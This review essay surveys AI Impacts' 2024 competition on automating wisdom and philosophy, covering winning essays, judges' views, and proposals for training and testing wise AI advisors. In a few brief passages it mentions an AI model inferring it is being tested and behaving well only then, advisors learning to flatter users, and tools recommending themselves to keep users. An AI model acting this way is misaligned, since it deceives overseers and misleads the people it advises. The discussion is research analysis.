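The announcement listed four groups of questions. The first was about wisdom, such as what errors smart but unwise thinking is prone to, and how to measure wisdom. The second was about philosophy, including a proposal for a "science of philosophy" that would test models on questions whose answers the testers know but withhold. The third was about which parts of the research AI could take over in time and which would need humans. The last was about which institutions should do the work, and what would justify voters and officials in trusting an AI's advice.

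The competition drew 90 entries, only one of them obviously the work of a language model. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, published in October 2024, gave the top prizes to:

- Rudolf Laine ($7,000), for essays on wisdom and two kinds of optimisation
- Thane Ruthenis ($6,000), for definitions of philosophy and wisdom
- Chris Leong ($4,000), for essays on training wise AI
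- Gabriel Recchia ($3,000), for an essay on building datasets

Ten runners-up got $500 each. The judges were Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit; Linh Chi Nguyen, who works on how AIs make decisions; and the philosophers Bradford Saad and David Manley. Dai was meant to be the fifth judge but withdrew because of timing.

The original plan was a first prize of $10,000, a second of $5,000, and $2,000 for the best remaining entry in each of the four groups. The judges dropped the group prizes because many entries belonged to several groups and people disagreed about which. The judges also agreed more on which four entries were best than on how to rank them, so they split $20,000 among those four according to the judges' average views.

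### Wisdom as stored experience

The organisers defined wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". A plan lacks wisdom if every step is clever but the whole no longer serves its purpose. They defined philosophy as using thought to look for answers that nobody can observe, which makes it the study of unverifiable questions.

Laine, the first-prize winner, claimed that much of wisdom is amortised optimisation. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, distinguishes this from direct optimisation. Direct optimisation means solving a problem by searching through options at the time. Amortised optimisation means applying what has already been learned from past data and computation. The learning takes a lot of work but each later use takes little, so the initial work is spread over many uses. Laine thought this distinction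 matched the way people associate intelligence with youth, speed and new ideas, and wisdom with age, tradition and judgements that are hard to explain.

The game of Go shows the difference. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, so there are 250⁶, or about 240 trillion, possible sequences of six moves. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has a neural network trained on many games that immediately picks out promising moves. If it kept only five moves each turn, it would have 5⁶, or 15,625, sequences to examine. A second network estimates who is winning, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game. The networks are the amortised part and the search is the direct part, and AlphaGo needs both. In *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (2025), Cotton-Barratt later used AlphaGo to make a similar distinction between having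 knowledge and thinking flexibly.

Laine thinks grand strategy has the same structure. A government can't search through every way a war might go, so it relies on experience to decide which plans deserve thought. In his view, this is how stored experience helps avoid large-scale errors. He also uses examples from traditional societies, such as the Fuegians of South America, whose arrows take 14 steps, seven tools and six materials to make, a process nobody could have invented alone.

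Manley, commenting on an earlier and bolder version, thought Laine had picked the wrong feature to explain wisdom. Two arrow-makers might follow the same inherited method, one because she knows that generations have refined it and that she is unlikely to do better from scratch, the other out of superstition that would lead her to copy a harmful custom just as faithfully. Both rely on the same stored experience, but only the first is wise. For Manley, the difference is legible reasoning about when to trust a habit, meaning reasoning that people can follow and check. He added that selection often favours things that don't help anyone, such as an idea that spreads only because it is catchy.

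Laine used a good example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Manioc, a root crop, is poisonous unless people prepare it in a long and tedious way. Someone who asks why, and is told only that it has always been done this way, might try boiling it and find that this seems to work. Twenty years later they fall ill, and nobody makes the connection. Demanding a reason for every step would have been a mistake here. But Manley can accept this, because there is a short, legible argument for trusting the tradition as a whole, which is that people have prepared manioc this way for a long time and some harms take decades to appear. By the same argument, people can also judge when to stop deferring, for example once somebody can test the root for cyanide.

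### What happens to wisdom when change is fast

Before the industrial revolution, the young asked the old for advice, but today parents ask their children for help with technology. Laine built a simple model of this shift, in which *d* is the amount of fresh thinking in the world and *a* is the stock of past results that are still relevant. The higher the ratio *a/d*, the more useful it is to rely on accumulated wisdom.

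Suppose fresh thinking, *d*, grows at a steady rate *g* and old results lose relevance at a steady rate *k*. Adding up all past thinking, with older results counting for less, gives accumulated wisdom *a* = *d*/(*g* + *k*), so the ratio of *a* to *d* is 1/(*g* + *k*). With 2% growth and a 1% loss of relevance per year, accumulated wisdom is worth about 33 years of thinking at the current pace. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the ratio would eventually fall by nine-tenths, to about three years, and then hold steady. Laine tried constant, polynomial and exponential growth with several patterns of decay, and in every case the ratio either levelled off or rose in the long run. He concluded that fresh thinking would be unlikely to make accumulated wisdom irrelevant.

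That conclusion depends on growth settling at a steady rate. If the growth rate kept rising, as it might if AI kept speeding up AI research, the ratio would fall towards zero. Rapid change would presumably also make old knowledge go out of date sooner, which the model leaves out. Laine does say the model is less useful just after a very fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in AI abilities.

Millidge returned to the question in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), where he expects stored answers to increasingly dominate. He pictures everything a civilisation has worked out as a sphere, with fresh thinking at the surface and answers that are easy to look up inside. As the sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface. This is a special case of Laine's model. If the radius grows at a constant speed, fresh thinking grows with the square of time and the stock of answers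 with its cube, so the ratio of stored answers to fresh thinking rises forever. Under exponential growth, the ratio would level off. Millidge acknowledges that old knowledge needs upkeep, just as old websites become unreadable, but expects better technology to reduce the work. He calls the argument speculative.

Stored experience is least useful for situations without precedent. In an earlier post, Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The model learned from today's writing, so the better it is at predicting text, the more closely its answer will resemble what people today would guess. Laine suggests that AIs could instead help with strategy by running cheap war games and simulations.

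Laine is more worried about errors in how people frame a problem. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe had to keep adding small circles, called epicycles, to make their models fit. The ugliness and labour gave them a reason to look for something better. He suggests that if an AI had added the epicycles in the background, the wrong theory might have lasted longer.

### Philosophy as finding new ways to divide up the world

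In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis puts the framing of problems at the centre of philosophy, which the essay defines as the search for new ontologies, especially for the world as a whole. An ontology here is a set of concepts that divides some part of reality into pieces that people can study separately. For example, chemistry has atoms, molecules and reactions, which a chemist can study without knowing any psychology. On this view, solved problems leave philosophy because a good ontology creates a field that specialists can work in without thinking about everything else.

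Ruthenis uses an independence condition from the researcher John Wentworth to say what makes an ontology good. Once you know the high-level facts, you should learn almost nothing more about one part by examining the others. For example, if you know nothing about a spinning gear, you can infer a lot about the rest of it from finding that one patch is hard steel. Once you know the gear's material and speed of rotation, examining one patch reveals only small local defects. In symbols, with *H* for the high-level facts and *Lᵢ* for one part, P(*Lᵢ* | *H* and all the other parts) ≈ P(*Lᵢ* | *H*).

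A good ontology also has to work across its whole domain. Early chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Some materials got lighter when they burned but metals got heavier, so phlogiston needed positive weight in one case and negative weight in the other.

Ruthenis distinguishes finding an ontology from using one. Turning the specification for a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers is hard, but the concepts already exist. Finding new concepts requires searching through many possible ways to divide up a domain and testing them on many examples.

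Manley replied that this describes one thing philosophers do, and that others do it too. Physicists who ask whether strings are among the basic constituents of matter want a new ontology, yet they are doing physics. He would identify philosophical questions by asking whether evidence could settle them, even in principle. Ethics is a harder case for Ruthenis, who treats it as finding the general principles behind people's moral feelings. This requires first deciding which feelings to count, for example whether to leave out violent impulses. Ruthenis admits that this decision brings in an "ought", and the independence condition can't supply one. Much of the disagreement in ethics is about which feelings to count.

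### Wisdom as heuristics about heuristics

Ruthenis separately defines wisdom as heuristics about heuristics, or rules of thumb that predict what will happen if you rely on another rule of thumb. For example, someone who is reading at one in the morning and has to get up early might decide that one more chapter hardly matters, because it means losing only fifteen minutes of sleep. They make the same calculation after every chapter until it is 6:40. A week later they are in the same position. A smart but unwise person would repeat the calculation and find it as convincing as before, whereas a wise person would remember what happened the last time they reasoned like this and go to bed.

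The same pattern explains why a surgeon shouldn't kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Doing so seems to save more lives, but if doctors reasoned this way, people would stop going to them. Manley thought this account was more precise than Laine's. The account explains why GPT-1, an early language model made entirely by amortised optimisation, wasn't wise, and it also allows someone to work out a wise rule by hand, without long experience.

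Ruthenis concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be wise and good at philosophy. This is partly true by definition, because Ruthenis defines AGI as a system that can discover new abstractions wherever they exist. A system that was bad at philosophy would be a mere tool, unlikely to threaten humanity's existence unless people misused it. This does little to answer Dai's worry about AIs that are brilliant at science and poor at philosophy but influential anyway. Ruthenis also held in 2024 that language models could not discover new ontologies at all, which is harder to defend now that models solve open problems in mathematics.

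Even a wise AGI might carry out foolish orders. If its owner told it to earn as much money as possible by any means necessary, it would interpret the order skilfully without asking whether a wiser owner would have given it. Designers could build an AGI that does ask, but they would need some philosophical competence to see why they should.

### The case against wise AI

Oscar Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, which won one of the $500 prizes, objected to the competition's premise. Delaney thought the organisers' definition of wisdom suited generals and logistics experts, and hardly differed from good thinking. He proposed defining wisdom as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". In AlphaGo, this corresponds to the network that suggests moves, which can produce a top-rated move but not a reason for it. Similarly, people with a bad feeling about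 a stranger often can't explain it, and any reasons they give may be made up afterwards.

Delaney then argues that people must be able to check the reasoning of early advanced AIs, because these systems may be misaligned, or better than humans but not good enough to trust blindly. Since nobody can check an intuition this way, he thinks developers should build AIs that reason carefully and openly, and leave moral intuitions to humans. He contrasts a "Peter Singer AI", named after the philosopher who works out what common moral beliefs imply, with a "Dalai Lama AI" full of insights that nobody can verify. He would consider the second kind later, once people had good grounds to trust it. Leong commented that he held the exact opposite position.

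Delaney's title depends on his own definition of wisdom, because three other definitions give no reason to avoid wise AI as such. By the organisers' definition, a wise AI could point to the step where a plan stopped serving its purpose. By Ruthenis's, it could write down the rule about bedtime along with the evidence from last week. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, define wisdom as the ability to navigate intractable problems, such as ambiguous or completely new ones. They blame AI's failure to explain itself on a lack of wisdom, so by their account a wiser AI should be easier to check.

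The warning about intuitions that nobody can check still applies if wisdom is defined differently. Manley agrees with it, though he uses "wise" for the kind of judgement that Delaney calls "smart", so the two differ mostly over the word. Manley recommended that anyone who read Laine's essays also read Delaney's.

Another way to check an intuition is to look at its track record. People can trust AlphaGo's moves without an explanation if those moves win games. But a track record doesn't help with unverifiable questions, and it helps little with decisions that people make only once, such as what rights to give AIs. Delaney's argument is strongest on these questions, which were the subject of the competition.

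But careful reasoning still relies on intuition. AlphaGo's search concentrates on moves that its network scores highly, and an argument contains only the considerations that someone thought worth including. A human could check every step of the Singer AI's argument and still miss an objection it had left out, as readers in 1962 might have done with a defence of knowledge as justified true belief. The plan also requires AIs to report their real reasons, and it leaves moral judgement to humans, who Dai thinks are bad at it too.

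### What the judges concluded

In his closing comments for AI Impacts, Manley separated two goals that the competition had combined. One is to improve human thinking, which doesn't require a wise AI. For example, a program that maps the arguments in the philosophical literature would help without having any judgement of its own. The other is to make AIs wise, or to have them reach philosophical conclusions for us. The entries made Manley more optimistic that this is possible, but also more hesitant about whether to do it. He doubted that wise AI would be a useful step towards alignment, except possibly for systems that reason carefully and legibly about human values. He also noted that the goals overlap, since people can learn from an AI whose reasoning they can follow.

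Saad had expected big theoretical insights into automating philosophy to be extremely hard to find, and the entries strengthened that view. They also left him more optimistic about narrower theories and practical work, such as building datasets or small examples of philosophical mistakes that could be catastrophic in a more powerful AI. He had been somewhat sceptical about research on automating wisdom, but now thought it deserved more effort. He hoped senior philosophers, including Williamson, would work with AI researchers on the foundations, and most other people would choose narrower problems.

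Nguyen also had reservations about highly conceptual work because it takes so long to have any effect, though the two largest prizes went to conceptual essays. She and Saad warned people to read Ruthenis's essay critically, since it stated many claims without arguing for them.

Stuhlmüller thought the area "really needs a lot of work". He wanted essays to clarify the concepts, reason soundly, and connect with experiments, observations or working systems. He estimated that the average entry had 1 to 1.5 of these three features. Because different essays had different features, he saw no inherent obstacle to an essay having all three, and he suggested that people take any of the essays and add what it lacked. He also thought that none of them directly addressed some of the best questions in the announcement, especially those about planning ahead and about institutions.

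Laine's, Ruthenis's and Delaney's essays lack experiments. Delaney's would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give people good and bad advice from an AI, sometimes with the AI's reasoning, and see whether the reasoning helps them reject the bad advice or only makes it more persuasive.

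## Proposals for building and testing wise AI advisors

A wise AI advisor is an AI system that helps people make better decisions but leaves the decisions to them. Chris Leong, who won third prize in the competition, compared four ways to train one in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*. He called his ratings of them "essentially hot-takes".

For example, a health minister might have to decide whether to license the release of mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. The release could wipe out a species that transmits malaria, but might be impossible to undo.

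### Four ways to train an advisor

Leong's favourite approach is to imitate people whom the developers consider wise. The developers would start with a model trained on internet text, train it further on better and better writing, and then train a separate copy on each chosen person's words. The minister might consult models of a malaria doctor, an ecologist and a diplomat. The doctor's model might stress how many children will die during a delay, the ecologist's might recommend a trial on an island, and the diplomat's might ask whether neighbouring countries have agreed. Leong thinks such disagreements would discourage people from trusting any one model too much.

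He also argues that imitation is easier to check than wisdom. Developers can ask a living ecologist whether the model has got her views right, whereas it may take decades to find out whether advice was wise. For a dead thinker, they can test the model on writings held back from training. But an accurate imitation is only as wise as the original, and somebody has to choose whom to imitate. Leong replies that every approach involves subjective choices and that this one at least makes them visible. The wisest people may also refuse to take part. Dai's warning about imitation applies too, since a model trained on what people have said may miss how they would change their minds.

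The direct approach is to train a single model on examples of wise answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, much as companies already train chatbots. The minister would get one fluent recommendation, perhaps a phased licence with monitoring. But the model may learn to please people. If the minister asks about "this long-overdue licence", her wording reveals the answer she hopes for. Ratings from many people may also blend incompatible views. In Leong's example, Warren Buffett may give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but a mixture of their principles could be foolish. Leong would combine several defences against these problems, such as a second model to detect flattery and manipulation.

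In the principled approach, researchers work out what wisdom consists of and then train an AI to advise accordingly. An AI trained to take special care with irreversible steps would give the minister a recommendation and explain the reason for it. But if the researchers had overlooked the harm from delay, the advice would ignore the people who catch malaria in the meantime. Leong doubts that fifty years would be enough to finish such a theory, because each new school of researchers would find huge gaps in the work of the last. He thinks a few core principles might be enough to start an AI improving its own wisdom.

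In the scattergun approach, a model chooses from a fixed collection of sayings and anecdotes, and learns from users' ratings which ones to show. The minister might get both "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost", with no help in choosing between them. Because the model can't write anything new, it is less able to mislead her, though it could still learn to select sayings that suit her opinion. Leong rates this approach as feasible but weak.

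AI Impacts published the judges' comments, which were mixed. Nguyen found the overview useful but was not convinced that imitation is the best approach, and suspected that Leong's bullet points hid gaps in the argument. Saad nominated the essay for a top prize because it weighed rival proposals and the obstacles to each. He wanted somebody to try the proposals. Nobody appears to have trained advisors in all four ways and compared their advice.

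### A wisdom explosion

In an intelligence explosion, an AI makes itself more intelligent, uses its new intelligence to improve itself further, and so on. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong suggests aiming for the same process with wisdom. Although this could happen inside one AI, he prefers a system of people and AIs, ideally spread across several cooperating organisations, in which better advice helps people build better advisors. The process could eventually stop, as long as it had passed the human level by then.

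Leong expects an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe because the technology would spread, attackers would have an advantage over defenders, and competitors would race. Reckless groups would gain most, since responsible ones need time to work out what to do. He thinks wisdom would favour the responsible. Reckless people are less likely to want it, and they would struggle to start gaining it because that takes some wisdom already. If they succeeded anyway, they might realise from the advice that they were being foolish. He also hopes that wise advisors could run on fairly weak models, since the wisest people are not always the cleverest. Developers would then have less reason to build dangerous models.

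The argument works best if wisdom includes good intentions. A dictator may want strategic advice but not moral advice, and Leong's own example of useful wisdom includes strategy and coordination. Leong argues that wisdom might build on itself because wiser people are better at recognising good advice. But even a well-meaning group with a mistaken idea of wisdom could choose advisors who share it, and their advice would make the group more confident in the mistake. Leong partly recognises this problem, saying that the people involved must not be so ideological that they can't escape such a trap. He also grants that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom, because many problems that require intelligence have known solutions.

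Leong later led a project on wise AI advisors at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on safety research, and then started a weekly series of posts called Wise AI Wednesdays. He still likes imitation but now thinks it would be arrogant to settle on one approach so early. He wants some people to build things while others work on the theory, because theorists easily overlook practical problems that could make a project fail. Funders were more interested than he expected, so he now spends part of his time attracting people to the field.

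### Training narrower skills

Gabriel Recchia's prize-winning essay, *Should we just be building more datasets?*, breaks wisdom into skills that help prevent large-scale errors, and proposes collecting examples of each. One skill is spotting arguments that mislead by leaving out facts. Another is foreseeing side effects, for which a dataset might include a business plan to buy a large quantity of a rare mineral. The plan looks sensible but would take most of the world's supply and make some cancer treatments unaffordable.

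Recchia also wants models to notice when small errors have added up, even if they can't find the individual errors. Developers could ask a model to put subtle mistakes into correct arguments, keep the altered arguments that fool it, and then train it on ways to tell that something is wrong. An easy way in algebra is to put the answer back into the original equation. Someone solving 3(*x* − 2) = 2*x* + 5 might wrongly expand the left side to 3*x* − 2 and get *x* = 7. Substituting 7 gives 15 on the left and 19 on the right, so there must be a mistake somewhere.

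Philosophical arguments seldom allow such a check, so Recchia's plan will help philosophy only if models that learn to find errors in other subjects also get better at finding them in philosophy. The essay treats this as an open question and proposes training models on some subjects and testing them on others.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the data, in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its errors. Leading models differed in how well they found the errors, so researchers can study oversight by having a model that does badly on a dataset stand in for a human supervising a more capable AI. But none of the datasets covers philosophy or ethics.

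Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel focus on a more specific skill they call cross-context deduction, which means drawing a conclusion from premises in separate training documents. For example, a model might be trained on an ethics paper claiming that pain is bad only if somebody remembers it, and on a medical text reporting that some sedated patients feel pain and then forget it. Together these imply that the patients' pain isn't bad, which is a good reason to doubt the ethics paper. Popper and von Stengel argue that language models are worse at this than at related kinds of reasoning, and that it is particularly important in philosophy. They suggest benchmarks to measure the skill and training methods to improve it.

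Manley was not persuaded that philosophy depends on deduction more than other subjects do, since a philosopher can usually recast a deductive argument as one that only makes its conclusion likely. He also thought the paper used "context" in two senses. For people it meant a field of study or source of information, and for models it meant the text they are given.

Nguyen liked the approach of picking a well-defined skill, but guessed that training this one would do net harm, because the benefit to philosophy would not justify the advance in dangerous abilities. An experiment on a related skill, inferring the best explanation, suggests how this could happen. The experimenter trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which always replied in German. After a few German replies in a conversation, GPT-4o tended to identify itself as that chatbot. It failed a similar test with a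 chatbot that favoured words beginning with vowels. A model good at such inferences could use training data about AI testing and clues in a conversation to infer that it was being tested, and behave well only during tests.

Recchia sees a similar risk with datasets but considers it small if training only elicits skills that models already have. Recchia makes an exception for a dataset that greatly improves a model's general planning, since it might give the model a dangerous new ability.

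### Tools that need no wisdom of their own

Other entrants wanted AI to help people think without having to be wise itself. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed using it to map every paper in PhilPapers, a large database of philosophy. Readers could see where the two sides of a debate disagree and which objections nobody has answered, and philosophers could earn credit for filling real gaps. Readers would have to interpret the map carefully, because philosophers sometimes leave an objection unanswered because it is bad. The map also couldn't show objections that nobody has thought of.

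Maximilian Noichl built a small map of this kind and described it in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*. Noichl collected 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and used a program to pick out phrases that might name a position or argument. GPT-4o then recorded a definition of each position, the passage where the author takes a stance on it, and a score for that stance from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). This gave 6,059 distinct positions. The map places papers close together if they cover similar subjects and take similar stances.

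The layout looks sensible, with papers about the mind in one area and papers about AI's effects on society in another. Papers supporting the Chinese room argument, which says that a computer could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language, are separate from papers opposing it. But this is weak evidence that GPT-4o read each paper correctly. A stricter test would compare its scores with those of philosophers who know the papers.

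Noichl settled for a map because 2024 models produced stale debates and had trouble applying an argument to a new subject. Noichl also complained that models couldn't reliably work out which European countries start with Q. When Noichl asked OpenAI's newer o1-preview to check the draft for typos, its reply noted that no European country starts with Q.

In *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher"), Takeshita and Matsuda present a system that writes commentaries on philosophy papers. Language models rated the commentaries as reasonably coherent and well structured, but these ratings are weak evidence about whether a philosopher would learn anything from them.

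Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley want AI to support government decisions by answering both the questions officials ask and the ones they should have asked. In the mosquito case, the system might point out that nobody has said who could halt the release once it began. They recommend that organisations such as the RAND Corporation, which advises the US government, start building such systems now and expand them as they gather data. At first the AI would mostly summarise experts' views. Later it would guide their discussions, and eventually it might largely replace them.

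Manley gave this as an example of a system that needn't be wise. The summaries don't require wisdom, but working out what a minister should have asked takes judgement, and replacing her experts takes even more. The plan also assumes that developers will first fix faults such as invented facts and misleading accounts of how the AI reached its answer. Nguyen agreed that governments should adopt cheap tools for making better decisions, but didn't think the proposal was concrete enough to make adoption much easier.

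Forethought has continued this line of work with *Design Sketches* (2025), which describes five tools that others could build to help people decide what to trust. One would add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, and another would highlight rhetoric.

In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden explain why so few such tools exist. Two years earlier the models weren't good enough. Many useful tools would probably work now, but nobody has put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build powerful tools quickly, and it will become harder to know which to trust.

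People can judge a forecasting tool by its track record, but they are poor at telling whether an explanation of a concept has clarified it or only feels satisfying. An AI trained on their ratings of such explanations could therefore become persuasive without becoming more accurate. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden fear that the resulting bad advice could lead humanity to hand the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat ones that deserve moral concern. They also worry that an early, mediocre tool could keep its users by recommending itself. They suggest making tools open to inspection and starting to collect human judgements about wise decisions now, since extra AI labour may not speed up the collection much.

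### AIs that grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog proposes having AIs grade their successors. Human philosophers would first grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers like their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could run several of these sequences and trust the answers on which the resulting AIs agree.

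The plan assumes that, at every step, graders can recognise philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog points out that recognising the work of Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, as very good philosophy is easier than doing philosophy at his level. This may stop being true at some point. The ideal follower of Kant and the ideal utilitarian may also reason equally well, in which case better reasoning would never settle their dispute.

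Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden ask how to ensure that small errors in the early AIs shrink over time. In a simple model, each generation inherits *r* times the previous generation's error and adds a new error of size 1. If *r* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2. If each generation slightly exaggerates its teacher's mistakes, so that *r* is 1.1, the total reaches about 16 after ten generations and keeps growing. Researchers could estimate *r* in mathematics by checking answers, but they can't do this in philosophy, where agreement between ladders may only reflect shared mistakes.

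The human graders at the bottom matter for the same reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that people's biases can lead them to make systematic errors when evaluating AIs more capable than themselves. They reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight method, and questioned its findings.

The first AIs may also set standards that later ones can't easily change. Suppose an early AI commits itself to doing whatever the wisest version of its original self would have wanted, and takes this to mean a version that assigns probabilities the same way the original did. If it later decides that this method was wrong, the commitment still binds it. So people can't leave every hard question about wisdom to later AIs, because the first ones need a reasonable idea of what it means to become wiser.

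### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested a plan that Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One AI might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. Developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the unverifiable questions to the AIs that did best.

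The plan works only if the same ways of reasoning succeed on both kinds of question. Suppose the AI that prefers simple theories wins because simple theories predict physical events well. When asked about ethics, it might adopt a simple rule, such as maximising total happiness, and dismiss every intuition against it. Its record in physics would not be evidence that ethics is simple. The tests might also miss the most important differences between candidates. Two AIs could make identical weather forecasts but disagree about how far to trust moral intuitions, because weather forecasting doesn't use them.

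An AI could still start from the wrong intuitions, but Bentham's Bulldog expects a superintelligence to lack the usual human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because it is hard to picture. Tests of 38 language models, the largest of them from early 2025, give some reason to doubt this. Models that ranked higher in general ability tended to have a larger share of reasoning errors that matched common human fallacies, although the correlation was modest (0.36). The better models didn't necessarily make more errors overall, and a superintelligence might be different.

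As a further safeguard, Bentham's Bulldog would combine the views of several of the best AIs, to reduce the effect of any one AI's peculiar mistakes. Researchers could try a simpler version today by finding the prompting methods that most improve a model's forecasting record, then testing whether those methods also improve its ratings of philosophical arguments. The full plan starts with several superintelligent AIs, so it couldn't help with any irreversible decision people make before they have those AIs.
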